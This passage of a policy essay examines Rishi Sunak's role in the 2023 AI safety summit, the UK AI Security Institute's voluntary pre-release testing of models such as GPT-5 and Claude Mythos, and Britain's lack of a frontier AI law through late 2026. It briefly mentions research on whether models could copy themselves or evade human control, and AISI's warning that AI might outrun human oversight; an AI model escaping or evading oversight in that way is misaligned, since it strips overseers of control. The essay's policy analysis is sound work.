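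This is a good answer to anyone who thought the summit had ignored present harms altogether. Sunak could also argue that other bodies were already working on those harms, while hardly any government was testing frontier models. It is a weaker answer to Neff and Kak, who were concerned about market power. A testing scheme that relied on the goodwill of the biggest companies gave governments a reason not to challenge that power. The companies were also both consulted beforehand and present at the summit, which gave them more influence than people who were only consulted.

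### Did the post lead to the summit?

With hindsight, the post looks like the first sign of the summit. In it Sunak called for working together, and a week later, in Washington, he announced an international meeting. He and his officials used the experts' warning to argue for the summit. The UK Government cited the warning in the announcement, and in October Sunak quoted it as grounds for leaders to act and listed the summit as one of the actions.

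That does not show that the statement gave them the idea. Sunak had discussed AI with the other G7 leaders in Hiroshima before the statement came out. The post's call to work together was not new either, since his spokesman had said almost two weeks earlier, on 18 May, that no country could solve the problem alone. According to TIME, whose chronology is doubtful, Britain was already planning a summit by the meeting of 24 May.

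Sunak gave his own account in May 2026 on *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Tools and Weapons, the podcast hosted by Microsoft president Brad Smith. When Smith asked what had inspired the summit, Sunak said that "a particular moment" had led to it, the lab leaders' visit to Downing Street. They told him that the technology was improving faster than they had expected and that he would have to deal with new risks while in office. He thought about it overnight and told his team the next day, "We need to do something about this." He did not mention the statement or the post when explaining how the summit began. If he remembered correctly, he made up his mind on 25 May, five days before the Center for AI Safety published the statement.

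This conflicts with TIME's account of who brought up the risks on 24 May and whether the idea of a summit came before or after the meeting. Sunak's order of events fits the documents better because it explains why there is no mention of a summit in the joint text of 24 May, and why the announcement two weeks later had no date or venue. In both versions, though, the idea of a summit came before the statement was published.

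Neither is strong evidence. Sunak was describing events from three years earlier, and by then he was an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. His account, in which responsible companies warn a prime minister who then acts decisively, also makes both him and the companies look good. Still, he had no obvious reason to leave out the statement, which he had willingly quoted in 2023.

The summit would probably have happened without the statement, and almost certainly without the post. The statement may have made it easier to arrange. Sunak recalled that people in the British government doubted they could organise it in six months, and a public warning from several hundred experts must have helped against those doubts and with other governments. The lab leaders had signed the statement and, by Sunak's account, also prompted the summit. If Sunak had asked his staff for a summit on 25 May, he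 already had one in mind when he wrote six days later that countries needed to work together.

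## 2024 to 2026: what became of the policy and of Sunak's views

Sunak lost the July 2024 general election to Labour, but AISI survived the change of government. Its staff were the people in Whitehall most likely to have taken the careful look that Sunak had promised in the post.

### Testing by consent

The AI Security Institute's website lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in annual funding and over £15 million in research grants. Marta Granados Hernández writes in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis that the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. She is not a neutral judge of the institute's access to AI labs, because she is a Google public policy fellow and Google DeepMind is one of the labs that provide it.

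Her best example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Before the launch, AISI's testers found over a dozen weaknesses that people could have exploited to make biological weapons, and she reports that OpenAI fixed them all in time. Early access was meant to achieve this, and officials didn't need a law to do it. But OpenAI could fix the weaknesses and still launch GPT-5, so the case doesn't show what a company would do if AISI's findings were a reason not to release a model.

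Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, comes closer to that situation. It is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, even when it has only the finished program and must first reconstruct the source code. Attackers can use such flaws to break into systems, and defenders can use the same knowledge to fix them. Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. According to CEPA, AISI was the only non-American body given access to evaluate the model's safety, and within a week it published an evaluation warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

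That work was useful because a company has commercial reasons to exaggerate what its model can do, so a bank or a power company has more cause to act on a warning from a government laboratory. But Anthropic had already decided to hold the model back. On Tools and Weapons in May 2026, Sunak attributed the outcome to decisions by individuals and to Anthropic's willingness to talk to the American administration. His host, Microsoft's Brad Smith, gave much of the credit to persuasion by the White House. Neither man said that AISI's findings had affected the decision.

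In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work "invaluable" in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release. It also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when their own safety assessment differs from the government's. Sunak's deal of June 2023 had covered only access, and only in loose terms. The MPs also found that nobody independently verifies the companies' safety claims, which makes it hard for outsiders to know what a lab did with AISI's results.

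Sunak has defended AISI's lack of power as deliberate. He said on the podcast that he had been "at pains to say" the institute was not a regulator, and that this was "key to buying the trust of the labs". He may well have been right in 2023, when the government had no testers and no reputation. That defence is weaker now that companies want AISI's opinion, as Anthropic apparently did with Mythos.

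### From safety to security

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This formally removed bias from its remit, which at its founding had ranged from bias to loss of control.

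Critics could reasonably suspect that ministers were dropping the word "safety" to please the US government. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance had warned that regulation would slow innovation.

People who worried about biased automated decisions had good reason to complain. Those who worried about extinction had less, because AISI still lists research on whether AI systems behave as intended, how to control systems that do not, and whether models could copy themselves or evade human control. This research addresses the fear Sunak described in October 2023, that humanity could lose control of AI completely.

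Sunak seems to approve of a narrow remit. He said on Tools and Weapons that some people had used the security agenda to "catch lots of other things that they cared about", and that drifting into social questions had made the agenda partisan. He added that this was "not what we did in the UK". That is only partly true, since his government had included bias and social harms in AISI's original remit.

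Better evidence that AISI had kept its old concerns came on 30 November 2026, when Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the institute briefing him on the growing risks. AISI's staff wrote that AI on its present path might outrun people's "ability to oversee and control" it, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes both passages.

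In October 2023 officials wrote only that there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat. The 2026 letter goes further because its writers said what they thought could happen if nothing changed. But the passage that Burnham read out refers to "potentially significant consequences for harm", which is much vaguer than extinction. Two days later Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was less guarded and suggested that he was worried about possible human extinction, according to *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026).

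### Still no law on frontier AI

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. By early December 2026 it had not passed such a law or introduced a dedicated bill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to demand access to a model or halt its deployment.

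The closest thing to a law is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government put forward in October. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, wrote that ministers would gain "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and punish those that refused. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest measure, meant to help the government understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats. Under that account, consultation and secondary legislation would follow.

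Both could be right, if the clause is broad and ministers intend to use it narrowly. Even on Elle Smith's reading, the bill would reach AI developers indirectly. If an energy company or data centre depended on a model, the model's developer could count as one of its critical suppliers. That might cover many frontier models in practice, but it is a cybersecurity power and would not require every lab to submit its models before release. The bill had not yet passed at the end of November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) summarises the bill's main provisions without mentioning any power over AI developers.

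Ministers had seemed to be preparing for firmer rules. In a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, said that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. Sunak had made the same point when he spoke of companies marking their own homework. But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a frontier AI law and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reported that Reynolds feared Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quoted Reynolds as saying that it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away". Officials also worried that AISI might lose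 its early access to American systems if the government created a new regulator.

The danger is real, since the leading models come from companies abroad. Elle Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. These figures give Reynolds only limited support. Britain had no frontier AI law that could explain its 7%, and most models reached the EU without delay despite its AI Act. A stricter British law might put off more companies, but these figures don't show whether it would.

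His argument also supports the MPs' complaint about voluntary access. If he is right, AISI will keep its access to the labs only as long as Parliament doesn't regulate them. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

The government prefers to seek international agreement before considering dedicated legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He proposed that humans be able to step in when a system goes wrong, that developers report risks and incidents, and that independent experts be able to check developers' work. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help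 with evaluation.

Much of this repeats what happened in 2023. Burnham consulted Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November and planned to speak to Altman. He called for guardrails and international cooperation, and said he did not want to be alarmist. He has more resources than Sunak had, including an established team of testers and another £500 million from the Budget, which AISI has to share with cyber defences and measures to protect schools, hospitals and councils.

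### Sunak's views since leaving office

Sunak became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, and said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife founded. Both companies have a direct interest in how governments regulate AI, and Anthropic is one of the labs whose cooperation he praises. In *Rishi Sunak On AI*, an interview for PoliticsHome, Elliott (2026) called him a man "paid to keep the regulators at bay".

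A month after taking the jobs, Sunak told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, "The right thing to do here is not to regulate." He said that companies such as OpenAI were "working really well" with the security researchers in London who tested their models. Olson (2025) concluded in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* that his view had "softened considerably" since the Bletchley summit.

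Sunak's position on legislation had little room to soften, since he passed no AI law as prime minister and had ruled out a rush to regulate, but his reasons did change. In 2023 he had called such laws premature, though probably necessary in the end. By November 2025 he was citing the companies' good behaviour, and he gave Olson no hint that a law might follow later. One quoted sentence is thin evidence for a change of mind, but it sounds more settled than anything he said in 2023.

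His emphasis had changed by 19 February 2026, when he spoke at the AI summit in New Delhi. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026), he recalled that the first summit "began with safety" because there were new risks to avoid. He then spent most of the speech on farming, health and education, and told countries to "adopt, adopt, adopt". He now presented safety mainly as a way to win public trust, because "people don't adopt a technology that they are scared of". He had also wanted to reassure people in May 2023, but he was then responding to a warning about extinction, which he didn't mention in New Delhi.

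He also said the labs were working with AISI to test models before deployment, "ensuring their safety". Testers can find faults, as they did in GPT-5, but they cannot guarantee they have found them all. AISI was far less confident in its letter to Burnham that November.

In the PoliticsHome interview, given while Keir Starmer was still prime minister, Sunak talked mostly about jobs. He feared that AI might destroy jobs faster than new ones appeared, which he called "certainly not so implausible that a leader should just assume the best". He had made much the same argument about extinction in October 2023. He regretted that he had not "spoken to the country more about the change that is coming" while in office, and said AI should be one of a prime minister's three or so personal priorities. But he feared that public distrust would lead to AI being "regulated or banned or just not adopted",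 so he still saw regulation as something to avoid.

Mythos seems to have changed Sunak's view a little. On Tools and Weapons he defended his decision to pass no new AI law, but said that "we probably can't just have an ad hoc approach to this anymore". He wanted a threshold to define which developers the rules covered. Those developers would submit their models to an independent expert body, preferably one with links to government, and he called this "the bare minimum". He also complained that "we haven't codified it", referring mainly to the informal arrangement between Anthropic and the American government. That sounds like a call for legislation, but he went on to ask for "guidelines, guardrails" and a framework without saying whether they should be legally binding, which left "guardrails" as ambiguous as it had been three years before.

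If he did mean a binding rule, he went further in May than Reynolds was willing to go in December. Anthropic could also accept that position, as Sunak partly acknowledged when he said of his praise for the company, "I'm an advisor at Anthropic and I would say this, wouldn't I?"

In the interview, Sunak also said companies had agreed at Bletchley to share their models with government institutes before deployment, though the November 2023 document committed them to much less. The dangers he focused on were cyberattacks and job losses, and he did not bring up extinction or loss of control. He does not appear to have commented publicly on extinction risk in autumn 2026 either, when Burnham and Narayan were both raising the dangers of advanced AI.
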